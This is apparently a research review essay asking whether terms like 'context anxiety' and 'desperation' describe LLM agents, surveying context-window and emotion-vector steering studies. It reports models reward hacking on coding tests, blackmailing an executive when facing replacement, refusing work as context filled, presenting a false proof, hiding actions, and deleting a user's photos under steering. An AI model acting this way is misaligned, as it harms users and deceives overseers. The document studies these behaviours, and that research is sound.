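All three models did worse with the larger window. GPT-5.4 fell 4.3 percentage points below its score in separate sessions and Claude Opus 4.6 fell 7.1 points, though both had stayed within a point of those scores with the smaller window. DeepSeek v4 Pro's drop grew from 6.1 points to 15.1. This doesn't conflict with Cognition's experience, because Cognition raised the stated limit and kept the amount of text the same, while Froger and colleagues let the text grow.

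Their results also show that an agent can do less work late in a session without rushing. The models wrote 20% to 60% fewer tokens per task than in separate sessions. In another set of tasks, where the agent was a personal assistant on a simulated smartphone, the drop began with the second task, long before the context window was nearly full. The agents were reusing scripts they had written earlier. In the programming tasks, they inspected fewer files because they already had information about the codebase.

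In the two programming tasks just before each summary, Opus 4.6 wrote only 50% as much as it did in separate sessions, and in the two tasks just after, it wrote 60% as much. For DeepSeek, the figures were 29% and 46%. Froger and colleagues attribute the increase to the summary, which removes some of the knowledge that had let the agents skip steps. The pattern looks very much like context anxiety, as if the models rushed as the window filled and relaxed once there was room again, but the share of tasks they solved didn't change noticeably. To show that an agent is rushing, one therefore has to show that it leaves out work the task needs.

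### Resets and later models

In a 2026 post on long-running agents, Anthropic reports that its own engineers also saw Sonnet 4.5 rush, so strongly that compaction alone wasn't enough. They had to use context resets, which clear the window and start a new agent with a written handoff describing the work so far and the next steps. The resets solved the problem but made each run slower, more complicated and more expensive.

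A reset would help whatever the cause, so the failure of compaction is more informative. Compaction frees up much of the window, so a model that knew how much room it had left should stop rushing. Perhaps the model's estimate didn't include the freed space, or the summary described the work as nearly finished and the model kept wrapping up. An anxious state may also have persisted, but only through the text that survived compaction. An experimenter could delete every mention of limits and wrapping up from the summary and see whether the model still rushes.

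Opus 4.5 showed little of this behavior, so the engineer who built the newer system dropped the resets and ran each agent in one continuous session with compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says the resets had become "dead weight". Training may have made Opus 4.5 calmer, but the model may also have rushed less because it didn't receive a running count of tokens. Anthropic lists only Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 as models that receive one. If Opus 4.5 never read that it was almost out of room, the belief explanation predicts that it wouldn't rush. Giving it the same messages as Sonnet 4.5 would show whether the training or the missing count made the difference.

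In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz describe another case, from a different company. A model in the coding tool Cursor began refusing work as its context window filled, saying the task seemed too big. They reduced the problem by changing the prompt, but they give no figures and don't name the model.

Current models can still stop too soon. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* lists "finishing long tasks" as a topic in its guide to Claude Fable 5.2, and early stopping in long agent prompts as a topic in its guide to Haiku 5.5. But agents stop early for many reasons, so these topics don't show that the models are reacting to a full context.

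### Models that ignore a stated limit

A low stated budget doesn't seem to make every model rush. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues, 2026) tested a small open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, on repairing faulty Python functions. When the prompt stated a budget of 1,532 tokens, which the software didn't enforce, the model still used 9,281 tokens per attempt on average, compared with 10,088 when the prompt gave no budget. It also fixed slightly more of the functions with the stated budget, 76.5% against 73.5%, so there was no sign that it harmed its results by cutting its work short.

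When the software did enforce the budget, the model succeeded in 53.5% of attempts with no added sentence, 57.9% when the prompt stated the limit, and 60.7% when the prompt instead contained an irrelevant sentence of similar length. A countdown on every turn did no better than a neutral line. An added sentence can therefore help for reasons unrelated to its meaning, which is a reason for caution about Cognition's reminders.

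So a stated limit doesn't automatically make a model rush. The model probably has to learn in training that such limits matter, as Sonnet 4.5 did. Some agents make the opposite mistake. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that five leading models were consistently too optimistic about their budgets and kept using them on tasks they were unlikely to complete. An agent that doesn't know its budget can't adapt to it. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro made about 14 searches whether it was allowed 30 or 100.

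### A study that measures something else

In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) tried to measure context anxiety directly by giving six models the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with $n$ disks takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves, so the answer quickly becomes very long as disks are added. Another language model checked the reasoning for remarks that the full answer would be too long to write out, and runs with such remarks counted as anxious.

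Among runs by the same model, and after allowing for the number of disks, the anxious runs were 15 percentage points less accurate than the others. When they succeeded, they used 54% more tokens. But these are correlations, and a model that is already doing badly may be more likely to remark that the answer is too long.

Some of the remarks were also probably correct. The 12-disk puzzle takes 4,095 moves, and Igbinedion and colleagues estimate that a Claude model needs about 25 tokens to write each one. A full answer would therefore need about 102,000 tokens, but both Claude models were limited to 64,000. Sonnet 4.5 still solved 2% of these puzzles, so the estimate may be too high. A model that doubts its answer will fit may just have calculated the length correctly.

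Igbinedion and colleagues think that models give up because they overestimate how many tokens they need. Their evidence is that, when asked to count the tokens in their answers, models overestimated by about 24% in the anxious runs and underestimated by about 19% in the others. But the models counted after finishing, so the counts don't show what a model believed when it gave up.

The results for individual models suggest that the study probably measures a reluctance to write very long answers rather than the behavior Cognition saw. Anxious remarks accompanied 73.4% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures but only 10.7% of Sonnet 4.5's, even though the term became famous because of Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 3.7 isn't on Anthropic's list of models that receive a token count.

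Training does seem able to change that reluctance. Igbinedion and colleagues trained a small open model, GPT-OSS-20B, on correct solutions without anxious remarks, all for puzzles with an even number of disks. On puzzles with 7 disks, the rate of anxious remarks fell from 0.63 to 0.34. On puzzles with 5 disks, accuracy rose from 76.7% to 83.3%, whereas training on all correct solutions, anxious or not, lowered it to 46.7%. If there were 30 puzzles, as in the main test, the gain is only two puzzles, but the gap between the two kinds of training is eleven. Changing which solutions a model imitates can change this habit whether or not anxiety caused it.

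### Changing only the countdown

The clearest official evidence for the belief explanation is Anthropic's *Task budgets* feature, which lets developers give later models, such as Opus 4.7 and Fable 5, a token budget for a whole task. The model sees a countdown and paces itself by it, but the budget is advisory, so the model can exceed it.

Anthropic warns about two mistakes. If a developer's program counts the same text against the budget more than once, the countdown drops too fast and Claude wraps up earlier than it needs to. If the budget is clearly too small, such as 20,000 tokens for several hours of programming, Claude may refuse the task, do a much smaller version of it or stop partway. Anthropic advises raising the budget before looking for any other cause. It doesn't publish trial counts here either, but it attributes the early stops to Claude pacing itself to the budget, which the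 feature is designed to make it do.

Developers can also set the remaining budget by hand, so the missing experiment would be fairly easy to run. A researcher could send the model the same half-finished task many times, stating that 20,000, 60,000 or 120,000 tokens remain, and count how often the agent completes the work. Two further groups of runs would keep the figure at 20,000, with one adding a soothing sentence that has no information about the budget and the other a neutral sentence of the same length. The neutral sentence is needed because Nabi and colleagues found that even an irrelevant sentence can help. If the soothing sentence does no better than the neutral one, a belief about the remaining room is enough to explain the rushing. If it does clearly better, the "anxiety" explanation will have correctly predicted a difference that the "belief" explanation did not.

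## Desperation, calm and mood: emotion concepts inside a model

Adding soothing words is an indirect way to test whether an agent is anxious. Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can also look for a trace of the emotion itself, then strengthen or weaken it. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) did this at Anthropic with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model whose rushing led to the term "context anxiety". In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, they describe finding patterns of activity that correspond to concepts such as "desperate" and "calm" and that affect what the model does.

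They call these effects functional emotions. An internal representation of an emotion's concept causes the model to behave somewhat as a person with that emotion would. The term doesn't imply that the model feels anything.

### Finding a vector for each emotion

The researchers had Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which a character experiences a given emotion. For each of 171 emotion words, it wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics, about 205,000 in all. They then ran the stories back through the model and recorded its internal activity at each token. They averaged this activity over each story from the 50th token on, because the emotion should be apparent by then.

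Let $\bar h_e$ be the average for the stories about emotion $e$, and $\bar h$ the average over all the emotions. The difference between them shows what is distinctive about $e$, but it can also pick up features of the text that have nothing to do with emotion. To reduce this problem, the researchers recorded the model's activity on emotionally neutral text and found the main directions in which it varied. They then removed those directions from the difference:

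$$v_e = (I - UU^{\top})(\bar h_e - \bar h)$$

Here $U$ contains enough of the neutral directions to account for half of the variation in the neutral text, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The result, $v_e$, is the emotion vector. It is active at a token when the model's activity there points strongly in the vector's direction.

A vector found in this way might only detect emotional vocabulary. To check, the researchers gave the model a message from a user who had taken some Tylenol for back pain, and changed only the dose. As the dose rose from safe to life-threatening, the "afraid" vector became more active just before the model's reply, and the "calm" vector became less active. A number like 8,000 isn't frightening in itself, so the vectors must reflect the model's interpretation of the situation.

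The direction in which the vectors differ most also corresponds to how pleasant people rate each emotion (a correlation of 0.81), and the next corresponds to how intense they rate it (0.66). Sofroniew and colleagues aren't surprised by this, since a simple analysis of the emotion words might give the same result. The match is a sanity check and doesn't show that the vectors have any effect on the model.

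### Preferences, cheating and blackmail

The researchers tested what the vectors do by steering, which means adding a vector to the model's activity while it runs. They began with preferences, having Sonnet 4.5 choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities, such as being trusted with something important or helping someone defraud elderly people. They turned these choices into an Elo score for each activity, like those used to rank chess players. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score high, and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score low.

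Steering with the "blissful" vector while the model read an activity raised the activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity otherwise chosen half the time would be chosen about 77% of the time after the first change and about 15% after the second. Across the 35 vectors tested this way, the more strongly a vector was already associated with preference, the more steering with it changed the model's choices (r = 0.85).

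Those were single choices. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the same research, shows changes within a session more clearly. In one example, Claude had to write a function that would add up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Its first solution was correct but too slow. The "desperate" vector's activity started low, rose after each failed attempt and was highest when Claude considered cheating. Claude then noticed that all the test lists shared a mathematical property, and wrote a shortcut that worked only for lists with that property. The vector's activity subsided once the tests passed.

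This alone could be a coincidence, so the researchers also steered the model on similar tasks that it couldn't solve honestly. The model cheated more when steered toward "desperate" and less when steered toward "calm".

A desperate person is more likely to cheat than a calm one, so the folk term predicted both results, but the rival explanations did not. If a model only copied the pattern in its context, a series of honest failures should lead to another honest failure. Neither copying nor attention dilution gives a reason to expect a vector taken from stories about desperate people to make a model cheat at programming.

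The model's wording did not reliably show the influence of these emotion concepts. When the researchers reduced "calm", Claude cheated more often, wrote outbursts in capital letters and asked whether it was supposed to cheat. When they increased "desperate", cheating rose by just as much, but Claude's reasoning sometimes read as composed and methodical. A supervisor who watched only for emotional language would have missed those cases.

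The researchers found a similar effect in a test where a model that is about to be replaced learns of an executive's affair. An early, unreleased snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Steering toward "desperate" raised the rate, and steering toward "calm" lowered it. Steering away from "nervous" also raised the rate, as one would expect if nervousness makes people hesitate.

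But strengthening a vector doesn't always produce more of the same behavior. A moderate amount of the "anger" vector increased blackmail, whereas a large amount led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company, which left it with no secret to use as blackmail.

### Desperate for a moment, but not in a mood

The "desperate" vector behaved like a brief emotion rather than a lasting mood. Its activation rose when attempts failed and fell when the tests passed, whereas a person might stay shaken for the rest of the afternoon.

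The emotion vectors mostly represent the emotion relevant to the current passage or the words about to follow. When Claude writes a story, they follow the character's emotions and may return to Claude's own at the end. They also distinguish between the speakers in a conversation. Across eight prompts, the vectors' activity just before Claude's reply predicted the tone of the reply well (r = 0.87), but was only weakly related to their activity at the end of the user's message (r = 0.11).

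Sofroniew and colleagues found no evidence that the assistant has an emotional state that persists in its neural activity. But a model can recover an earlier tone by attending to earlier tokens and using what it represented there, including their emotional content. Unlike a person, who can stay in a bad mood after forgetting the quarrel that caused it, a model has to get its tone from the context every time.

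One of their examples shows that the tone of earlier text can affect how a model processes later text. In two versions of a message, a user wrote that their marriage had been "really hard" or "really good" lately, then described an anniversary party in identical words. In the model's later layers, the "happy" vector stayed more active throughout the party description when the marriage had been good. The difference peaked early in the description but was still pronounced just before the reply, which could be either celebratory or careful. So if a chatbot seems to stay gloomy, the sad passages still in its context may be enough to explain it.

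Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, found that an emotional trace can last even when nothing in the text reveals it. They had models describe two meaningless places, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2", over six visits to each. The models then reread the descriptions, and while they read about one of the zones, Berg and Kaiser added a vector for pleasant or unpleasant states. They then removed the vector and asked each model where it wanted to continue.

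In five of the seven models, the more pleasant the added state, the more the model favored that zone. Random vectors of the same size had effects near zero, and vectors for contrasts such as large and small had weaker effects than the emotional vector. The trace survived in the key-value cache, where a model stores intermediate results for every token it reads so that it doesn't have to compute them again. These stored results differed between conditions even though the words were identical.

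This effect seems to be tied to the zone and not to the model, though it resembles a mood that outlasts its cause. When the descriptions were about visits by someone called Maya, steering moved the model's own choice about as much as before (0.99 to 1.08 times as much in the three models tested). The models also predicted that Sam, who had never visited either zone, would prefer the one they had read about in a pleasant state, so they had apparently learned that the place was good. This experiment couldn't have detected a more general lift in mood, because that would have made both zones more attractive and canceled out in the comparison.

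The finding is also consistent with using $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c)$ to describe the model in ordinary use. If nobody steers the model, the weights and the text determine the contents of the cache, and processing the same text again produces essentially the same cache. Any hidden emotional trace is therefore part of how the model processes its context and can't build up separately from the text.

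The evidence therefore supports "desperate" much better than "mood". To test convincingly for mood, researchers would put a model through a series of failures, have it succeed, and then look for effects on an unrelated task. For comparison, they would give a second model the same transcript with the emotional content removed.

### Desperation, or nowhere left to go

Steering shows that a vector can change behavior, but not that the vector represents only what its name suggests. In the stories, desperate characters are usually also short of time and options. The words that the "desperate" vector makes more likely include "urgent" and "bankrupt".

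Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, argues that models represent situations, such as being watched or running out of options. Because people describe situations in emotional language, vectors taken from emotional stories will partly match the representations of those situations. If so, steering with the "desperate" vector would work because that vector resembles the representation of an agent with no legitimate way forward, and the emotion itself would explain nothing.

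Peiris draws on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on a later model's behavior. According to the card, vectors for positive emotions made the model take more destructive actions, while vectors for negative emotions and personality traits made it stop and think. "Paranoia" and "perfectionist" both had this second effect, although only one of them is an emotion. Peiris thinks both put the model in a careful, risk-aware context.

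In another episode, the model tried to prove an unprovable statement. "Desperate" rose during its honest attempts and fell when it settled on a trivial approach. "Hopeful" and "satisfied" then rose as it presented an incorrect proof. Peiris finds this hard to explain in terms of emotion, since the model had achieved nothing.

But a person who mistakenly thinks they have solved a problem is satisfied too. Peiris also argues that if desperation were the cause, steering toward it should always make the model sound desperate. That isn't convincing either, because people can hide their desperation. The situational explanation is about as hard to refute as the persona explanation, since someone can always describe a situation that fits whatever the model did.

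The evidence about personality traits is more damaging because it means a change in behavior after emotional steering isn't specific to emotions. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) reports similar evidence from steering with a "hack direction" that isn't named after any emotion. In one of its six scenarios, the model lied in 25% of runs when steered strongly away from hacking and 65% when steered toward it. In another, there was no clear trend.

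Some of any steering effect may also come simply from disturbing the model. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, controlled for this in two small Qwen models that judged whether tweets were positive or negative. They removed the part of the models' activity that corresponds to eight emotions, then did the same with random parts of about the same size. Removing the emotional part lowered accuracy by only 2.39 and 1.10 percentage points more than removing random parts did. On sentences from film reviews, the extra loss was about 0.6 points and wasn't statistically significant. Khan and colleagues conclude that they haven't established a uniquely emotional mechanism.

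These models are tiny, and judging tweets is very different from cheating on a programming task. Random disturbance also probably doesn't explain Anthropic's results, because the "desperate" and "calm" vectors moved cheating in opposite directions. The situational explanation is still possible. Peiris proposes measuring the emotion vectors during episodes in which Mythos Preview hid what it was doing. If they stay flat while concealment features are active, monitoring emotions would miss some of the most dangerous behavior.

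An experimenter could also test the emotion and the situation separately. In one version of a coding task, the model would play a frantic programmer who has an easy, honest solution. In another, it would play a cheerful programmer who has no honest solution. If cheating depends on the lack of options and not on the programmer's emotional state, "out of options" is a better term than "desperate". The two terms mostly lead to the same predictions about what an agent will do after its tenth failed attempt.

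The two explanations differ more in the remedies they imply. If the emotion causes the cheating, making the model calmer should prevent it. If the situation causes it, giving the agent an honest alternative, such as permission to report that the task is impossible, would help more. The steering results support calming the model, but they don't show that this works better than offering an alternative. The results from Mythos Preview are also a reason not to simply make models more cheerful.

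### The same vectors in other models

Other researchers have found the emotional structure in several open models, but the effects on behavior are less certain. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) repeated the extraction in Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. The main direction matched people's ratings of pleasantness about as well as in Claude, with correlations of up to 0.76 and 0.83. For intensity, the correlation reached 0.45 with stories written by Gemma but stayed at or below about 0.2 with stories written by Apertus, whichever model read them. Some of what looks like a model's emotional structure may therefore come from the stories. The researchers didn't test whether the vectors affect behavior.

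*Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports, using a different method, that emotion representations are organized by pleasantness and intensity. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026), steering increased the activity of the intended emotion in all nine models tested, the largest of which had 3 billion parameters. This result is reassuring about the method, but it doesn't show whether steering makes a model cheat.

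The most direct replication is *Gemotions*, an open project that used 171,000 stories and the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model. It includes a version of the blackmail test with 100 runs per condition.

| Steering | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| Less calm | 91% |
| More desperate | 89% |
| None | 86% |
| More calm | 82% |

The blackmail rates fall in the expected order, but the differences are too small to support the project's claim that it demonstrated causal influence. With 100 runs per condition, the 3-point gap between "more desperate" and no steering could easily be chance, and even the gap between the highest and lowest rates falls just short of the usual threshold for significance. The model resorted to blackmail so often without steering that there was little room for an increase. The test is too weak to confirm or contradict Anthropic's result.

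*Gemotions* grouped its 171 vectors by similarity, and "tired", "bored", "sleepy", "weary" and "worn out" fell into one cluster. This shows that Gemma represents fatigue as a concept, as one would expect of a model trained on human writing, but not that the concept becomes active when the model works for a long time. Someone could measure these vectors at every step of a long task, then steer the model with the "tired" vector to see whether it makes more mistakes. There is no sign that anyone has tried this, though it would test the idea of a tired character much more directly than reading the transcript does.

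### Anxiety questionnaires

Before this work, researchers mostly studied emotions in chatbots by asking the chatbots about them. In *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues (2025) measured GPT-4's self-reported anxiety. Reading about traumatic events raised it, and mindfulness exercises then lowered it, though not to its original level.

We would expect this of an anxious person, but also of a model that continues its context. After a frightening story, anxious answers are a likely continuation. A relaxation exercise adds calmer text but leaves the story in place, so the answers should return only part of the way to their original level of anxiety. An experimenter could separate these explanations by asking GPT-4 to fill in the same questionnaire for someone who hasn't read the story. If those answers become just as anxious, the scores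 reflect the tone of the text more than any state of the model.

The scores do show that emotional text changes what a model writes next, which matters if people use it for mental health support. Ben-Zion and colleagues also cite earlier research in which anxiety-inducing prompts affected models' behavior and increased their biases. A higher score may therefore be a useful warning even if nothing in the model resembles anxiety. When the University of Zurich announced the study, it was still unknown how the effect develops over longer conversations.

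### Asking changes the answer

A better test compares what a model reports with what researchers can measure inside it. Martorell and Bianchi (2026) did this in *Don't Ask*, using eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters. Each model had 100 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user. After every turn, they asked the model in a separate copy of the conversation how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was, on a scale from 0 to 9. They also trained a probe for each state, which measures the model's activity in a similar way to an emotion vector.

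Over the ten turns, the models rated themselves increasingly happy, interested and focused, while the probe scores for all three fell. The falling interest score meant a shift toward boredom, but the probe may only reflect how lively the replies sounded, so this isn't good evidence that models get bored. It does show that a model's self-reports can move in the opposite direction to the best available measurement.

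Part of the problem was that asking for a rating shifted the probe readings. Just before a model gave its rating, the readings were typically about three standard deviations from their values after an ordinary message. A question about the length of the last reply shifted them just as far, so the mention of feelings wasn't the cause. Even where ratings and probe readings were clearly related, the readings from before the question explained only 2.0% of the variation in the ratings, compared with 13.6% for those from after it.

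The ratings weren't very specific either. With four probes to choose from, a rating was most closely related to its own probe in 9 of 32 cases, and chance would give 8, though a finer comparison did show a slight preference for the right probe. When the researchers instead asked the models how the user felt, the answers were closely related to the models' ratings of themselves. Larger models gave more distinct ratings for different states, but their ratings didn't match the probes any better.

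Even so, the ratings did depend on the models' internal states. Steering along a probe while asking the question changed the rating in the expected direction in 25 of 32 cases. But the ratings mostly reflected the state after the question, rather than the one the researcher wanted to know about.

Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, found an even larger gap between what models report and how they behave. Ferrara steered three open models with a vector that earlier researchers had linked to pain, and asked them whether anything had changed. Qwen2.5-32B named pain in none of 2,880 steered trials. Yet when it could either delete a user's photographs or turn on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials, compared with 16% to 29% when steered with a sadness vector.

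The information was available inside the models, since a probe could tell pain from sadness almost perfectly just before they answered. After some extra training, the two smaller models could report it on every new task. Without that training, they almost always said nothing had changed. This result may differ from Martorell and Bianchi's because the questions took different forms. A request for a number can reveal a small shift, whereas Ferrara's models could choose "nothing".

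Berg and Kaiser saw a similar mismatch between what a model says and what it does when they gave OLMo-2-32B a tool that removed any active steering. When the steering was at full strength, the model removed unpleasant steering on about 35% of turns and random steering on about 7%. In one turn, it used the tool and also wrote that, as an AI, it had no personal experiences. So an agent's statement that it is fine or exhausted is little help in predicting how it will work in the next hour.

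### A reassuring message to a failing agent

A user can't steer a commercial model directly but can send it messages. In *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models*, Santana and Vico (2026) tested whether reassurance affects an agent that keeps failing. They gave Qwen3.5-4B 50 tasks and a command-line tool that always returned an error. Once the model had tried at least five times and its predictions had become clearly more uncertain, they sent it one of five messages or none.

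The reassuring message told the model that the failure wasn't its fault and added, "You can stop if you want, or try something different." An impersonal version made the same points in the style of a system notice. Two technical messages, one of them in the first person, suggested a possible cause and another approach. The fifth message was the reassuring one with its words in random order.

| Message | Average attention weight on it | "Desperate" score | Gave up |
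|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 8% |
| Technical, impersonal | 0.25 | 0.40 | 8% |
| Technical, first person | 0.30 | 0.27 | 12% |
| Reassuring, first person | 0.43 | −0.08 | 36% |
| Reassuring, impersonal | 0.47 | 0.17 | 14% |
| Reassuring, scrambled | 0.55 | 0.31 | 8% |

Giving up was the sensible choice because the tool was never going to work. Without a message, the model tried about 33 times on average. With the personal reassurance, it tried about 27 times, and in the runs where it gave up, its final messages were all coherent.

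The scrambled message received the most attention, probably because its word order was so unusual, but it had no effect. This is further evidence that attention weights are a poor guide to influence.

Santana and Vico argue that the emotion scores didn't predict how often the model gave up either. Both reassuring messages moved seven of the eight scores in a similar way, for example toward "calm" and "resigned", but only the personal one made the model give up much more often. The "desperate" score fits better. It was lowest after the message that led to the most giving up, and its order across the five messages matches the last column of the table. With eight scores, there is roughly a one in four chance of finding such a match even if none of them matters, so the match is a reason to repeat the test rather than a finding.

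The wording offers a simpler explanation. Only the reassuring messages said that the model could stop, and one said so more directly ("You can stop if you want") than the other ("the option to stop is available"). Santana and Vico acknowledge that this difference could account for some of the effect. They also tested only one small model, whose emotion scores came from stories and may not be accurate for an agent running commands. Testing permission and sympathy in separate messages would show which one the model responded to.

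## The general arguments for and against psychological terms in AI research

AI researchers have argued about psychological terms for fifty years, and whether to call an agent "desperate" or "out of options" is a new case of that argument. Some think these terms lead people to believe things about a program that nobody has shown to be true. Others think avoiding them hides real similarities between programs and people. Most of this debate is about "understand", "believe" and "think", and not all of it applies to "tired" or "bored".

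### Names that assume the answer

McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, complained about "wishful mnemonics", names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL that programmers give to parts of their programs. A programmer can call the main loop UNDERSTAND before the program has understood anything. Other people then mistake the name for a description of what the loop does, and the programmer is the most likely to be fooled. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell quotes the passage in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) and thinks the field is still full of such names.

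McDermott proposed calling the loop G0034 and then trying to convince people that G0034 does some part of what we mean by understanding. The Fatigue Index, for example, would detect repetition just as well if it were called G0034.

The argument needs two premises. The first, which is plainly true, is that a name is no evidence of an ability, because researchers can choose any name they like. The second is that people treat names as evidence anyway. McDermott supported this with experience, including their own. According to a summary by Ireson-Paine, they admitted to the mistakes they ridiculed. Mitchell adds that IBM's scientists knew their Watson system didn't read as people do, but that shorthand like "read" can still shape how experts think without their noticing. This is plausible, but Mitchell gives examples and doesn't measure the effect.

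A researcher can use the word "tired" to think up experiments, such as trying a pause, a reward and a change of task, and still keep it out of the effect's name until the results support it. This answers the best objection to a neutral name like G0034, which is that it suggests nothing to test. McDermott left room for adopting the psychological name later, since he accused the programmer of begging the question only "until proven innocent".

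### Treating a program as an agent

The philosopher Daniel Dennett justified mental terms by how well they help us predict behavior. To predict a chess program's next move, we could work from the physics of the chip or from the program's code, but both would take very long. It is much quicker to assume that the program wants to win and knows the rules, and then look for the best move. Dennett called this the intentional stance. In the definition Shanahan quotes, it means interpreting an entity's behavior by "treating it as if it were a rational agent".

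On this view, we are entitled to say that the program wants to win if that assumption predicts its moves well and nothing simpler does. The program doesn't need feelings or anything like a brain.

Dennett's defenders can argue that the intentional stance is worth taking only when it predicts something that a simpler description misses or predicts only with far more work. This condition rules out saying that a stone wants to reach the ground, because the wish adds nothing to the law of gravity. It therefore gives them a reply to the objection that the stance succeeds too easily. The condition is nearly the same as asking for a discriminating prediction.

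People also take the stance too readily. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, describe an experiment by Heider and Simmel in which viewers saw pursuit, fear and escape in the movements of triangles and circles. They also discuss the ELIZA effect, named after a simple early chatbot whose users read understanding and empathy into its replies. The philosophers Cappelen and Dever point out that this impression quickly disappears with ELIZA but survives long conversations with a modern model. Freire and colleagues reply that accuracy can decline in long conversations, and that a lasting impression could just be a stronger ELIZA effect. A vivid sense of talking to someone doesn't show that the user's predictions come true, which is what matters.

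Dennett's intentional stance is limited in explaining changes within a session because it assumes a rational agent, while "tired" and "lazy" describe ways of falling short of rationality. A rational agent that wants to finish the job and knows the rule has no reason to break it at step 90. When a system stops behaving rationally, as when a chess program crashes, Dennett would have us examine its code or hardware instead of asking what it wants.

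So the stance supports some psychological terms better than others. "It believes it is running out of room" fits well and correctly predicts that Devin would stop rushing once its stated context window was larger. Boredom is an intermediate case, since leaving a dull task for a better one can be rational. But calling a model "tired" predicts nothing without a theory of how tired agents fail, which would have to come from research on people.

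### Shorthand that carries too much weight

Shanahan accepts the intentional stance as shorthand but thinks it can mislead when applied to language models. If we say that a friend knows Burundi is south of Rwanda, we assume the friend could look at a map, ask other people and change their mind. A bare language model can't do any of this, because it only computes likely continuations. So "know" implies much more about the friend than about the model. People don't forget this when they talk about a watch or a phone, but they do when a model answers like a person.

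Shanahan considers the objection that training may have produced internal mechanisms that deserve words such as "belief", because such mechanisms are the best way to predict text. He answers that a bare model would still have nothing outside its text to check its words against, and that only a larger system containing the model could revise its beliefs in response to evidence from the world.

This reply was stronger in 2022 than it is now. Today's agents run their own code, read the errors and change their plans, which is at least some of what Shanahan asked for. But models don't always revise well after an error. Gumaan's small models became more likely to repeat a faulty call after reading that it had failed.

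Shanahan wrote about belief, knowledge and reasoning, which all concern truth. Tiredness doesn't, so his point about checking words against the world doesn't apply to it. His worry about hidden implications applies even more. When we call a colleague tired, we expect rest to help because we assume they have a body that recovers with rest, but a model with fixed weights has no such body.

Shanahan suggests a sensible way to decide such cases in a footnote. Asking whether a system "really" believes something means asking whether we would still want to use the word if we knew more about how the system works. By that standard, "forgetful" was a good description of Claude Code in March 2026, because the word still fit after Anthropic had found the bug responsible.

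### The case for psychological description

Hagendorff and colleagues defend the methods of psychology on practical grounds. Users encounter and care about a model's behavior, which is often too complex to predict from what we know of its weights. Many interesting behaviors appear only in very large models, whose internals are the hardest to study. Outside researchers can't look inside the commercial ones at all, but they can still run experiments on them.

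But Hagendorff and colleagues also want to identify the ability or strategy behind a model's outputs, because a record of which inputs lead to which outputs covers only the cases somebody has tried. If an experiment can identify that ability or strategy, researchers can predict how the model will handle new cases, how other training data would change it, and where it will fail. Human psychology has had some success in guiding this work. For example, they cite a study by Dasgupta and others which found that language models, like people, reason more accurately about familiar and believable situations than about abstract ones.

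They also borrow a distinction between competence and performance. People who make a mistake in easy arithmetic haven't lost the ability to add. This caution is useful here because an agent that breaks a rule late in a long session may still be able to follow it, just as Kruthof's models could still recite their rules.

The obvious objection is that tests designed for people may measure something else in a model. Hagendorff and colleagues report that earlier models often showed human-like biases that had largely disappeared in the newest ones. The newer models may reason better, or the test questions may have leaked into their training text. Either way, a bias that varies between model versions is a poor basis for general claims about how models think. Hagendorff and colleagues call for better controls, which seems right. But that defends psychological experiments, which could be done well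 on G0034 without showing that psychological terms apply to it.

Sofroniew and colleagues go further and defend the use of psychological terms. They argue that to predict what people write, a model has to represent how emotions affect them, because an angry customer writes a different message than a satisfied one. The developer can't specify what the assistant persona should do in every situation, so the model fills the gaps with what it has learned about people. If so, some of the mechanisms behind its behavior will resemble human psychology, and researchers who refuse to use psychological terms are likely to overlook those mechanisms.

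They agree that caution is often justified, since attributing emotions to models can lead to misplaced trust or attachment. But they write that refusing to use emotion words "comes with real costs". Their best example is a model that cheated more when steered with a "desperate" vector, even though its reasoning stayed calm and methodical. A team that had ruled out emotion words in advance would have had little reason to look for that vector.

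Peiris objected that the vector may represent a situation rather than an emotion. If so, a researcher could have found it with a list of 171 situations and never mentioned desperation. That is possible, but Sofroniew and colleagues had a list of emotions, and it worked. I think this shows that emotion words can be a good source of hypotheses. Sofroniew and colleagues also write that the words are "essential" for understanding these models, but their result doesn't show this, because nobody has compared a team that uses the words with one that doesn't.

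They suggest another risk, so far hypothetical. If a developer who dislikes emotional language trains a model to suppress it, the underlying representations could survive, and the model might learn to conceal them.

### Does the vocabulary steer research?

Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, measured how often researchers write about their systems as if they were people. They hid the name of the system in each sentence, for example "the model", and had a small language model called RoBERTa guess what belonged there. The score compares human pronouns with "it":

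$$A = \log\frac{P(\text{he}) + P(\text{she})}{P(\text{it})}$$

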